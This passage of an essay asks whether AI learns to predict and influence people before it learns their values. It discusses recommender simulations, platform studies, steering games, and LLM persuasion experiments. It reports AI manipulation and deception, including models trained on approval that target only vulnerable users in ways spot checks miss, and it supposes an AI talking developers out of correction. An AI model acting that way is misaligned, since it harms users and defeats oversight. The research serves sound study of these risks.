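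There is still an asymmetry, but it lies in what an AI can observe. The half bit of doubt depends on half the bidders being biased. If one bidder in ten had the bias, the remaining doubt would fall to about 0.23 bits, and if nobody had it, the bids would reveal every preference. Watching more bidders may not reveal how common the bias is. Suppose that, of a thousand bidders, 500 bid €40 for milk and €30 for dark, 450 bid €30 and €40, and 50 bid €50 and €20. We would expect exactly these figures if half the bidders preferred milk and a tenth had the bias, but also if a tenth preferred milk and half had the bias. Someone who bids €40 for milk and €30 for dark has a 90 per cent chance of preferring milk in the first case and a 10 per cent chance in the second.

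The AI can predict how everyone will bid while remaining completely undecided between these accounts. It can check its predictions against enormous numbers of bids, clicks and receipts, but none of this data can test its estimate of how many bidders are biased, which has to come from a normative assumption. Even the table contains such assumptions, since it leaves out people who really enjoy chocolate more when it has a pleasant description. The argument for power coming first therefore rests on the abundance of behavioural data and on people's slowness to agree on what counts as a mistake. It applies less to matters such as choosing a route to work, where what people do is a fair guide to what they want.

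### Could an AI be aligned without knowing what people want?

*Superintelligence 21* quotes Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, who proposes an alternative to giving an AI a goal. An AI called Arthur serves a person called Hugh. Before acting, Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action after considering it at length, then takes the one with the highest expected rating. Christiano expects this to capture most of the benefits of pursuing a goal, while being easier to define and less sensitive to errors. If it works, an AI can behave well without inferring a reward function, so the premise that alignment requires knowing R is too strong.

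Arthur may achieve less than an AI that pursues a goal. Christiano points out that in chess, Arthur should play good moves, which are not always the ones Hugh thinks are good. More importantly for the order of events, how Hugh would rate an action after long consideration is part of his policy, so Arthur has to become expert in the kind of knowledge that Gorman and Armstrong regard as a source of power. The phrase "at length" also contains a normative assumption, that Hugh's considered ratings are better than his quick ones. But if developers could agree on that single assumption, they would avoid much of the slow work of separating preferences from biases, and an AI might become safe to use at about the same time as it became good at predicting people.

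### Does predicting people give power over them?

An AI that predicts people perfectly may still be unable to influence them, just as a weather forecaster can't change the weather. Suppose that a hundred people could each be swayed by exactly one of ten messages. An AI that picked messages at random would sway about ten people, and one that knew everyone's policy would sway all hundred. If sixty people were unmoved by any message, the figures would be about four and forty. Knowledge multiplies the AI's influence by ten in both cases, but the AI still can't sway anyone whose policy contains no response it wants. The premise is therefore sound for any AI that communicates with people, but how much power the AI gains depends on how open people are to influence, which only experiments can show.

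*Superintelligence 20* quotes a different objection from the computer scientist Ernest Davis. To manipulate people, an AI needs a good grasp of what they consider moral, since it would be at a great disadvantage if it seemed completely amoral. The knowledge that makes it powerful would then include the knowledge it needs for alignment, and Davis finds it hard to see what would stop developers from getting it to follow the morality it understands. They could name a group of admirable dead people and tell the AI to do nothing that most of them would have seriously disapproved of. The people have to be dead so that the AI cannot change their minds.

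Davis is probably right that a skilled manipulator must know a lot about morality, but the knowledge it needs is about behaviour, such as how people react to apparent honesty or cruelty. A fraudster may know what makes a person look trustworthy. Developers also have to give the AI the instruction about the dead before it can resist, which is Bostrom's timing problem again, and the instruction has to refer to the right thing. One reader of the notes objected that if the instruction defined the dead people as those described in certain books, the AI could rewrite the books. Another replied that the goal should refer to the people themselves and that nothing prevents this. That may be so, but the developers would have to get it right before the AI became powerful.

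### Do the missing assumptions have to come piece by piece?

*Normative assumptions* gives the example of a rule that people are right when they say they regret something. If developers had to find thousands of such rules one at a time, an AI would have plenty of time to become powerful before they finished. But the rules may not be separate. *Humans interpreting humans* points out that people's models of one another, and of themselves, are very similar. Nearly everyone would agree, for example, that drunk people are worse at carrying out long-term plans. An AI that acquired this common model could get many of these normative assumptions at once.

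The common model is less reliable in harder cases. Most people would call it a mistake to pay more for chocolate because of a number mentioned by chance. A reader's comment on *Three anchorings* raises the case of a rude seller instead. The chocolate is just as good, but a customer may reasonably care about rudeness, so a lower offer need not be a mistake. The proposal to have an AI treat psychology research as roughly true has a similar limitation. In the discussion of *Preferences and biases, the information argument*, someone asked whether this approach would give the right assumptions to a reader who already understood human concepts. The reply was that it would not, but that it should come closer than other approaches and might become correct with further work.

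An AI must already understand people to use their common model or a library of psychology, and an AI with that understanding can predict much of what they do. Supplying the assumptions in bulk would therefore still make the AI powerful before it was aligned, but it could make the interval between the two much shorter, perhaps short enough for developers to manage.

### What would reverse the order?

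Alignment comes first only if an AI learns what people want, and adopts it as its aim, before it can predict them well enough to resist correction. Developers could try to achieve this by starting with preferences that people have already labelled as preferences, and holding back most of the records of behaviour until the AI acts well on the labels. The auction suggests that this could help, because an AI that knows only that someone prefers milk still has 1 bit of uncertainty, out of 1.5, about how that person will bid. The benefit would be smaller for people whose actions follow closely from their wants, because an AI that learns what they want can also predict what they will do.

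Teaching an AI human values early would not help much if those values stopped guiding it as it became superhuman. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, thinks AI companies' alignment plans might work, according to Reed's (2026) summary of a June 2026 interview with him. But he sees no compelling evidence that the plans will keep working through the step from human-level to superhuman AI, which he thinks could come within two to three years.

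Another way is to slow the growth of power. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* starts from the possibility that, in some realistic scenarios, AI will kill or disempower everyone unless people hold back its development to give alignment research more time. Bostrom now favours a later and shorter delay. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom compares launching a superintelligence to having risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal, and counts only the interests of people alive today. Suppose that they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, and 1,400 years if it succeeds and cures ageing. If the choice is between launching at once and never launching, launching raises life expectancy whenever

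(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

where x is the chance that it kills everyone. That is true for any x below about 97 per cent. When Bostrom allows for waiting while safety research lowers the risk, the best delay is usually under ten years, unless the risk starts very high and falls slowly. For many of the values that Bostrom tries, the best plan is to reach general AI capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, though a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

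These results depend heavily on excluding future generations, which Bostrom acknowledges by leaving that question to other work. The plan also accepts that capability will come before alignment, and relies on the pause to align the AI. During those months or years, the developers would be correcting an AI that already knew a great deal about people, including them. If that knowledge let the AI talk them out of a correction or the pause, the pause would have to come earlier, while the AI was still poor at predicting them.

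## A worked model: a video recommender that knows tastes or weaknesses

A video app can do little except choose what to show next, so it is a simple case of an AI with its own goal and limited means. Gorman and Armstrong simulate one to compare a recommender that starts out knowing people's preferences with one that starts out knowing their biases. Each day the recommender picks one of 1,000 new videos for a user and earns a reward of 1 if the user watches to the end and 0 otherwise. This goal differs from that of the user, who values time and enjoyment, and from that of the company, which wants customers to stay and spend.

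Every video has ten features, each with a score between 0 and 1. Five describe what people want from a video, such as its genre, story and characters. The other five are tricks that keep people watching, such as cliffhangers. Each user has ten matching numbers, which are five tastes and five weaknesses. To measure how far a video misses the user's tastes, we take the five differences, square them and add them up. The total is ΔR². The same sum for tricks and weaknesses is Δp². The chance that the user finishes the video is

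exp(−ΔR² − Δp²)

Gorman and Armstrong then score how much the user benefits. Doing something else scores 0, and finishing a video scores 10 − 100ΔR², so a video is worth the user's time only if ΔR² is below 0.1. The formula leaves out tricks, which can make people watch a video but can't make it better.

Suppose the recommender has to choose between two videos. The first misses each of the user's tastes by 0.1, so ΔR² is 5 × 0.01 = 0.05, but its tricks don't suit this user, so Δp² is 0.6. The user's chance of finishing it is exp(−0.65), or 52 per cent, and finishing it would gain them 10 − 5 = 5 points. The second misses each taste by 0.2, so ΔR² is 0.2, but its tricks work well on this user, so Δp² is only 0.1. The chance of finishing it is exp(−0.3), or 74 per cent, and the user would score 10 − 20 = −10. On average, the user gains 2.6 points if the recommender picks the first video and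 loses 7.4 if it picks the second. A recommender designed to maximize the chance that people finish videos will pick the second.

### What the five systems did

Four of the simulated systems pick whichever video the user is most likely to finish, and differ only in what they know at the start. To estimate what they don't know, they generate a thousand imaginary users, give more weight to those whose behaviour would match what the real user has watched and rejected, and predict from the weighted average. The fifth system, which is aligned, knows the user's tastes and always picks the video that fits them best. Gorman and Armstrong averaged the results over 150 simulated users.

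| System | Knows at the start | Videos finished | Daily benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | Nothing | Under 40% at first, then rising | Negative, between the taste and weakness systems |
| Taste | Five tastes | Between ignorant and all-knowing | Negative; the smallest loss, but growing |
| Weakness | Five weaknesses | Same as the taste system | Negative; a large loss at first, then shrinking |
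| All-knowing | Tastes and weaknesses | About 77% | About −2.4 |
| Aligned | Tastes, which it also serves | About 46% | About +3 |

We can roughly reconstruct these figures by hand. The all-knowing system minimises the total mismatch, and a 77 per cent success rate corresponds to a total of about 0.26. Because the formula for finishing a video treats tastes and weaknesses alike, about half of that, 0.13, is a mismatch with the user's tastes. A finished video is then worth about 10 − 13 = −3 to the user, and multiplying by 0.77 gives a daily loss close to the reported 2.4. The aligned system ignores tricks, so its videos match the user's weaknesses only by chance. If all the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the user has a 47 per cent chance of finishing a video that fits their tastes perfectly but has random tricks, which is almost exactly the aligned system's result.

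The all-knowing system knows exactly what the user wants, but the user would still be better off without it, because it uses that knowledge only to keep people watching. It gives up some of the fit with their tastes whenever a better fit with their weaknesses makes up for it in viewing time. A system can therefore know people's preferences without aiming to satisfy them. Whether users end up worse off than without the app depends on how much their other activities are worth. If a finished video were worth 15 − 100ΔR² instead, the all-knowing system's choices would earn users about 1.5 points a day, and the aligned system's would earn them over 5. The gap between the two systems is therefore a more robust result than the loss to users.

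The taste and weakness systems are equally successful because Gorman and Armstrong built the model that way, so the result doesn't show whether tastes or weaknesses are more useful for influencing real people. The systems differ in how much they harm the user because Gorman and Armstrong also assumed that only tastes count towards the user's benefit. In the simulated user's behaviour, a weakness for cliffhangers looks exactly like a taste for them, so the programmers had to make a normative assumption about which it was.

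The differences in harm also fade. As the taste system watches the user, it learns their weaknesses and begins to exploit them, so the user's losses grow. The weakness system learns the user's tastes and starts to offer slightly better videos. Both end up causing close to the same harm as the all-knowing system. Armstrong (2022), in *AIs should learn human preferences, not biases*, concludes that it is better for AIs of every level of power and alignment to learn preferences labelled as preferences than biases labelled as biases. In the simulation, following that advice reduces the harm only for a while. Gorman and Armstrong reason that an AI that knows only what people want must offer them a decent deal to get what it wants, but this is true only until it learns something else about them.

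Real users may suffer more than the simulated ones. In the model, exploitation harms users only by wasting their time, but people may also dislike knowing or suspecting that an app is exploiting them. Gorman and Armstrong cite work suggesting that recommenders can distort preferences as well as serve them badly.

### Grounded knowledge and sudden jumps

For each video, the simulated recommender receives the time the user stopped watching and a timeline of how prominent each feature is, but it uses only the average scores and whether the user reached the end. A person with these records might guess that people stop at the moment they like least, and could then learn something about the user from each stopping point.

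Gorman and Armstrong call an algorithm's knowledge grounded when it has symbolic data, such as ratings or search terms, and a way to connect that data to known things in the world. They give the example of Google Flu Trends, which used searches to estimate how common influenza was. It might have counted a question about a nose still dripping after last night's fight as evidence of flu, because it matched words without interpreting their meaning.

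The simulated grounded recommender received one of the user's ten numbers, chosen at random and sometimes one it already had, each time the user rejected a video. After seven rejections, it has on average 10 × (1 − 0.9⁷), or about 5.2, of the ten numbers, slightly more than the taste and weakness systems start with. Since users reject over 60 per cent of its videos at first, seven rejections should take about two weeks. The grounded system began as badly as the ignorant one, soon overtook the taste and weakness systems, and approached the all-knowing one.

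The grounded system in the simulation improved quickly but gradually, because it had to wait for each rejection. An ignorant system that had run for a year would already have stored hundreds of stopping points. If an update let it interpret them, it could become nearly as effective as the all-knowing system overnight, without collecting any new data. Gorman and Armstrong call this an overhang. Anyone who judged the system's power by its past performance would underestimate it. The simulation did not include this jump, but it follows from the set-up if the old records contain the same information as new ones.

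Armstrong describes a similar jump in *syntax semantics and symbol grounding simplified*. His example is a detailed encyclopaedia written in Linear A, a script that nobody can read. If someone finds a short text in both Linear A and English, the whole encyclopaedia becomes readable. The short text contains very little information compared with the encyclopaedia, but it is enough because the encyclopaedia's writer knew about the world. If the pages held random symbols, any key that turned them into a true account of the world would have to contain nearly all the information itself.

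A reader of the essay objected that a large enough collection of Linear A would not need a key, because the patterns in the writing reflect the same world that English describes. If so, grounding could come gradually as an AI sees more data, with no single moment when everything becomes clear. Viewing records are more like the encyclopaedia than like random symbols, because people with real tastes produced them. If a platform connected a language model to years of stored records, it could supply the key, because a language model can distinguish a question about a fight from one about flu.

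### Engagement and satisfaction on real platforms

Real platforms also reward their recommenders for engagement, such as clicks, replies and time spent watching. Gorman and Armstrong cite one experiment as a real-life counterpart to their model. Zhao, Harper and colleagues (2018), in *Explicit or Implicit Feedback?*, randomly assigned 1,508 users of the film website MovieLens to six recommenders and followed each user for a month. One recommender predicted how many stars a user would give a film. Another predicted whether the user would respond positively, for example by clicking for details, saving the film to a wishlist or rating it highly.

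The action-based recommender got more good and bad reactions than the rating-based one. Users responded positively to its recommendations on 14.7 per cent of front-page views, compared with 7.4 per cent. They also gave a low rating or clicked "not interested" on 5.2 per cent of views, compared with 2.0 per cent. They opened about 73 further pages of recommendations each, compared with 42, and users who browsed more of these pages tended to be less satisfied. Gorman and Armstrong take this as a sign that some clicks came from people who had trouble finding what they wanted.

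The experiment supports their model less well than they suggest. Average satisfaction was 3.03 under the action-based recommender and 2.89 under the rating-based one. This difference was not statistically significant and was in the opposite direction from the model's prediction. With only about 60 answers per question for each recommender, the survey could have missed a moderate effect in either direction. The extra browsing does not show that the recommender exploited a weakness, because people also search for longer when a recommender guesses badly.

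Zhao and colleagues also tested a recommender that combined predicted ratings with predicted actions. It kept most of the extra positive actions without a significant increase in browsing. Another recommender was designed to bring users back within a week, which is closer to what a company wants. It did not increase return visits, and its average satisfaction score was the lowest of the six, though again the difference was not significant. The researchers thought its simple model of users might explain these results.

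There is clearer evidence from Twitter. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 806 users. In February 2023, the researchers collected the first ten tweets that the site's engagement-based algorithm would have shown each user, along with the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users rated every tweet without knowing which list it came from, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

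Overall, users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices, by 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how much ratings normally vary). Among political tweets, they preferred the latest ones to the algorithm's choices by 0.18. The algorithm's political tweets were also much angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations, and its choices left users feeling worse about their political opponents. Twitter's own tests had found that people spent more time on the site when the algorithm was on. As in the simulation, a system can hold people's attention with material they would rather not see. But engagement seems to be a fair guide to what people want from most tweets, even if it is a poor one for political tweets.

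Ranking tweets by what users said they wanted did not remove the problem of telling preferences from biases. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked roughly twenty tweets for each user this way, the list became less angry. It also became less partisan, mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. The share of political tweets that were hostile to the user's opponents stayed about the same. Some people apparently want such tweets even after thinking about it, and somebody has to decide whether to count that as a preference or a prejudice. The small pool of tweets limits the result. Half of them came from the engagement algorithm, and a larger pool might have contained civil tweets from opponents that users would have welcomed.

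A later study of the same site, now called X, suggests how an engagement algorithm can go wrong without anyone telling it about human weaknesses. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users about their values and had a language model score posts for 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring. Users tended to follow accounts whose posts broadly matched their values, with a correlation of 0.30 on a scale from −1 to 1. But the algorithm tended to promote the posts that didn't match, and users' values had a correlation of −0.15 with the values it promoted.

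Replies are the likely cause. People's likes and reposts matched their values fairly well, but their replies matched them barely or not at all, presumably because people often reply to posts they object to. X's algorithm gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so a 1 per cent chance of a reply can count as much as a 27 per cent chance of a like. The algorithm therefore treats an argument as a strong sign of interest, much as the shopping assistant's developers treated regular purchases as a sign of what the shopper wanted.

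Epstein and colleagues have not yet tested this explanation with an experiment, and they have little data on replies. Only about 65 of the 961 individual actions they could score for values would have been replies. The mismatch also varied with politics in their replication, where the promoted values still conflicted with those of Democrats (−0.20) but agreed very slightly with those of Republicans (0.04).

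Because engagement is an imperfect guide, platforms could ask people what they think. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes an attempt to train a recommender on satisfaction questionnaires. The answers correlated strongly with behaviour such as likes and viewing time, which suggests that engagement and satisfaction are much more closely related than in Gorman and Armstrong's simulation. But completed questionnaires were extremely rare compared with clicks, which makes it hard to train a system on them. Milli and colleagues report that several large platforms already predict survey answers and use the predictions in ranking, and that this can make users more likely to stay, although engagement still has the most influence.

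Platforms can also change what they promote without learning anything more about their users. Northwestern University (2026) reported an experiment that compared an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed and one that gave less prominence to toxic posts and to people who post constantly. The third feed reduced users' exposure to toxic content without making the platform less enjoyable. At least in this case, a platform could show less of what holds people's attention with little loss of enjoyment.

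### When a platform gains from misleading its users

The simulated viewer never learns from disappointing videos and is just as likely to finish the next one, however many the recommender has shown. In *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation*, Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2024) study users who learn from experience, but slowly, and find that a platform's knowledge of these users' weaknesses can help or harm them.

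In this economic model, a platform offers products one at a time. Each product is either good, and worth 1 to the user, or bad, and worth 0. A user who buys a bad product eventually finds this out, but some bad products are "glossy", meaning something attractive hides their faults for a while. The researchers mention mobile games that tempt people with sophisticated graphics and often let new players win early. The platform charges whatever the user thinks the product is worth, so a user who gives it a 50 per cent chance of being good pays 0.5.

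Before the platform has much data, it has no more information than the user. It offers the most promising product until the user discovers a fault, then moves on to the next. On average the user breaks even. With data on many similar users, the platform can identify which products are glossy for a particular user. The user doesn't realise the platform can do this, and so learns nothing from what it offers.

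Suppose the user gives each of two products, A and B, a 50 per cent chance of being good. Half of all bad products are glossy, and no good ones are. The platform finds out that B is glossy and A is not. So B must be bad, and A's chance of being good rises from a half to two-thirds, because 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.25) = 2/3.

If the gloss wears off quickly, the user will soon find out about B, so the platform does better by offering A. The user pays 0.5 for something worth 0.67 on average, and so gains from the platform's knowledge. If the gloss lasts for years, the platform does better by offering B. No fault appears, so the user becomes more confident in B, and the price climbs from 0.5 towards 0.67 even though B is worth nothing. Offering A would be riskier for the platform, because the user has a one-in-three chance of discovering a fault and would then stop paying.

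Acemoglu and colleagues prove more generally that the platform always profits from knowing which products are glossy, while users gain on average if gloss fades fast enough and lose if it lasts long enough. This qualifies Gorman and Armstrong's conclusion that knowledge of biases is more dangerous than knowledge of preferences whatever an AI's power. Knowledge of a bias can benefit people if they will soon notice that it has been exploited and the exploiter depends on their coming back. Gorman and Armstrong's viewer, who never notices, is like a customer whose products stay glossy forever. The theory does not establish how long gloss lasts on real platforms, which may vary greatly between products such as a dull film and a game that people take months to regret.

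The two models also give different results when users have more choice. When gloss lasts, Acemoglu and colleagues find that adding products can make users worse off, provided there are already enough products and the user has little idea which are good. In the example, each product has a one-in-four chance of being glossy, so the chance that the platform has at least one glossy product to offer is 44 per cent with two products and 94 per cent with ten. In the video simulation, more choice should help. By a rough calculation, giving the all-knowing system 10,000 videos a day instead of 1,000 would reduce the mismatch with the user's tastes from about 0.13 to 0.08, enough to turn the user's daily loss into a gain of about 1.5 points. The results differ because a glossy product is always bad, but a video full of tricks can still be good. Whether a bigger catalogue protects people from a recommender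 therefore depends on how often they value the things that hook them.

Users in the economic model lose only because they don't know what the platform knows. If they understood, they could treat any offer other than the most promising product as a sign of manipulation, and the platform could not profit from its knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore suggest telling people more about how platforms use their data, as well as limiting data collection to declared purposes and helping competitors that can commit to different policies. Disclosure would work only if people drew the right conclusion from it, which is hard when they have to judge each recommendation without seeing the alternatives.

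## Does knowing people give an AI influence over them?

In the video simulation, Gorman and Armstrong wrote the users' weaknesses into a formula, so a recommender that knew those weaknesses was bound to benefit from them. Experiments on real people can show whether such knowledge works outside a formula. An AI might draw on facts about one person, such as age or politics, on general psychology, or on live feedback from what a person says or does while dealing with it. It might also know a lot about the subject under discussion. The premise that knowing what people would do gives an AI power over them concerns only knowledge of people. An AI that wins arguments about tax because it knows about tax also has influence, but that influence doesn't come from learning human values.

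### Steering choices through a model of people

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) built a system that steered people in simple computer games. They first trained a neural network on records of earlier players until it could predict each choice from the ones before it. Then they trained a second system against this network, rewarding it whenever the network did what they wanted. After that, they let the second system play against people.

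In one game, players chose between two squares and sometimes received a smiley face worth one cent. Before each turn, the system set which squares would pay out, aiming to steer players toward a target square. It had to give each square exactly 25 payouts over the game, but it could choose when. Once a player had settled on the target square, the system put payouts behind the other one, where the player wouldn't find them. The network had learned from 484 people, and the 157 new players chose the target square on 70 per cent of turns.

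The system had more influence when it was trained on how people in particular learn. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained a version against a standard learning algorithm instead of the human records, then tested both versions on the network that imitated people. The version trained on the human records got the network to choose the target on 76 per cent of turns, compared with 58 per cent for the version trained against the algorithm.

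The system in that game adapted to each player's choices. In another game, the system had no live feedback or information about individual players, so it could rely only on general psychology. Players had to press the space bar when they saw a common shape and hold back when they saw a rare one, which appeared in a tenth of the 350 turns. The system controlled only when the rare shapes appeared. It placed more of them towards the end, when people make more mistakes, but spread them out enough that players did not become alert. The 139 players made 11.7 errors on average, against 9.5 for people who saw the shapes in random order.

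The method works for both selfish and cooperative goals. In an investment game, players received 20 units in each of ten rounds and could give some to the system, which received three times that amount and decided how much to return. A version trained to earn as much as possible repaid generously at first to gain trust, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. Another version, trained to be fair, played with 155 other people. The first version earned significantly more from its 209 players, but the fair version left a smaller gap between its own earnings and the players'.

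These results support the premise for an AI that controls what people see, such as a recommender. The network could steer players by predicting their choices, without a separate model of what they wanted. But only a few cents were at stake, and players had little reason to care which square they picked. The results are therefore little evidence of whether an AI could talk someone out of a belief that mattered to them.

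### Prediction without explanation

Dezfouli and colleagues had to train a new network for each game. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) present a single model meant to predict people's choices across many experiments. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) reports that they made it by further training Llama 3.1 70B, a general-purpose language model, on Psych-101, a collection of records from psychology experiments. The resulting model, Centaur, predicted participants' decisions very well on a set of tests its makers call a "cognitive decathlon". They consider it a candidate for a unified theory of cognition, partly because training also seems to have aligned its internal workings more closely with human behaviour.

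Critics doubt that predicting behaviour amounts to explaining it. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour but not cognition, because it specifies no mechanisms of thought and could in principle fit data from any domain, including data that no human produced.

If the critics are right, Centaur has learned something close to a policy, π, without a planner or a reward function. That is a serious flaw in a theory of the mind, but a much smaller one in a system designed to influence people. It may still matter for steering, which tends to push people into situations the original data did not cover. Dezfouli and colleagues warn that predictions can fail there, and a model that had captured the actual mechanisms might do better. In principle, someone could train a steering system against Centaur, as Dezfouli and colleagues did against their networks, but good predictions in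 laboratory tasks don't show how well that system would work on voters or customers.

### Facts about one person

A chatbot has to influence people through conversation, and personal data might help it choose its arguments. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) had 820 Americans hold short online debates with either another person or OpenAI's language model GPT-4, on topics such as whether the penny should stay in circulation. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

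*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi and Gallotti, 2025) reports the final results from 900 participants. When GPT-4 had the personal data, the odds that participants moved towards their opponent's view were 81.2 per cent higher than in debates between people (95 per cent confidence interval 26 to 161 per cent). In other words, when GPT-4 and a human opponent were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4 per cent of the time.

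That figure compares GPT-4 with people, so it does not show how much the data helped. In the 2024 version of the study, GPT-4 raised the odds by 81.7 per cent with the data and by 21.3 per cent without it, though the second increase was not statistically significant. Dividing 1.817 by 1.213 gives about 1.5, so the data may have raised GPT-4's own odds by around half. With only 150 debates in each condition, this estimate is imprecise.

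*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a much larger project, found a much smaller benefit from personalisation. It covered 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. Some models received the participant's starting opinion and their reasons for it. Others had been trained on such information together with nine further facts, such as age and party. The average persuasive conversation moved people by 9.4 points. Across all methods, personalisation added 0.43 points to the model's effect, and no single method added more than 1 point.

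Smaller studies have had mixed results. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports two studies of charity appeals written by people and by language models. Personalised appeals raised more money than generic ones in only one study. Appeals personalised for the wrong kind of person did worst in both, so using wrong information about someone can make an appeal less effective than using none.

*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, argues that researchers should ask which kind of personalisation works best rather than whether it works, since a persuader with personal data can always choose to ignore it. The point is fair, and it means the small effects found so far are not an upper limit. These experiments also measure only what facts supplied in advance add to whatever the model picks up during the conversation, since even a model without personal data reads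 everything the participant types.

### What makes a conversation persuasive

Hackenburg and colleagues also gave the models different instructions. Models told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points, and models told to focus on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Two strategies from persuasion research did worse than the simple instruction: moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's moral values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic listening and personal stories. Each extra checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points of additional persuasion.

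Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, against people. Across four experiments with 6,923 participants, the models beat every group of human persuaders:

| Human persuaders | Points by which people moved | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
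| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers, but despite this experience with people, they were no more persuasive than the debaters, who are trained to assemble arguments. Human persuaders who said they had relied more on stories, values or open questions than on facts did no better than those who had relied on facts. The debaters were also coached using transcripts that showed how much each conversation had changed the listener's view and what the AI would have said in their place, but they improved by one point, which was not statistically significant.

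The models lost their lead over the coached debaters when the researchers limited the length and speed of their replies. An unrestricted model wrote almost 300 words per reply, nearly instantly, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. A model held to about 55 words per reply and a wait of a minute and a half made about 12 claims and was exactly as persuasive as the coached debaters. The limits changed more than the number of claims, so this doesn't prove that making fewer claims made the model less persuasive. But participants' ratings fell most for the strength of the model's arguments and how much they had learned, and much less for feeling understood. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness.

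Calling this advantage "knowledge of the subject" may be too generous. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants were almost completely unable to tell when a persuader was making things up. In the 2025 experiments, GPT-4o's claims were accurate 62 per cent of the time when it was told to focus on information, and 78 per cent otherwise. But lying did not explain the advantage, because one model explicitly told to invent facts was no more persuasive than before.

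Knowledge of how people respond did help when a machine learned it from data. In the 2025 project, Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 conversations to train a model that predicted, at each turn, how much a reply would change the listener's mind. The persuading model then drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to change the listener's mind most. This raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9. The gain averaged 2.3 points across the small and large open models, but was under 1 point for the leading commercial models of the time.

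This applies the method Dezfouli and colleagues used to conversation, with a predictor of human reactions guiding a system toward a particular reaction. Using the predictor added only 1.15 claims per conversation. If each claim adds 0.3 points, the extra claims explain about 0.35 of the 2.3-point gain, so most of it probably came from choosing replies that suited the listener or were better in some other way. The experiment cannot separate the effect of general psychology from that of live feedback, because the predictor used both.

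Changing people's opinions and getting them to act also seem to depend on different things. In Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, models asked people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Across two experiments with 14,779 people, a conversation increased signing by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. But the models and strategies that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 in one experiment and 0.18 in the other, and neither was distinguishable from zero.

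Concentrating on facts about the issue was the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures, at 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act produced 21.2 points, and combining all the strategies produced 23.7. Knowing general psychology therefore appears to matter more for getting people to act than for changing their minds. But the differences are modest, and every strategy worked. The extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause. An AI that knew who they were could presumably concentrate on them, which would make facts about individuals more valuable than the experiments on opinion suggest.

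### Learning to manipulate from users' approval

An AI can learn to find people's weaknesses without being told to look for them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models to earn approval, such as a thumbs up, from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users who were vulnerable to it. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify them and behaved appropriately with everyone else.

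Training would favour manipulating only vulnerable users, because it rewards even a tiny gain in approval. Suppose that 2 per cent of users are vulnerable, and that 60 per cent of users in both groups approve of an honest reply, while 90 per cent of vulnerable users and 20 per cent of the rest approve of a manipulative one. Manipulating everyone would lower the approval rate from 60 to about 21 per cent, but manipulating only the vulnerable users would raise it to 60.6 per cent. Such behaviour is also hard to catch, because someone who checked 50 conversations at random would have a 36 per cent chance of seeing no vulnerable users.

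In this study, the AI's influence clearly depends on knowledge of people, because the model has to tell from what a user writes whether manipulation will work. But the users were simulated, and the researchers decided which ones would be vulnerable. The study shows that training on approval can teach a model to find vulnerabilities where they exist. It doesn't measure how many real people have them or how much a model could influence those people.

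### Influence in everyday life

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds no evidence that AI persuasion is working outside experiments, even though every political campaign and intelligence agency can now use it. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, also thinks that AI probably does not yet out-persuade professionals in real life, though he stresses that no one can measure this well.

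The best evidence for the sceptics comes from an experiment on everyday use. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and recruited American voters to use it. Participants who already used another AI could bring a summary of their preferences written by that AI, and everyone had four weeks to get used to the new chatbot. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for eight weeks. One group's chatbot quietly argued against the user's opinion of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever there was a natural opening in the conversation. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them ended with a single, openly persuasive conversation on the subject.

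Eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point in support for a payment of $1,500 a month. One open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or about 21 percentage points.

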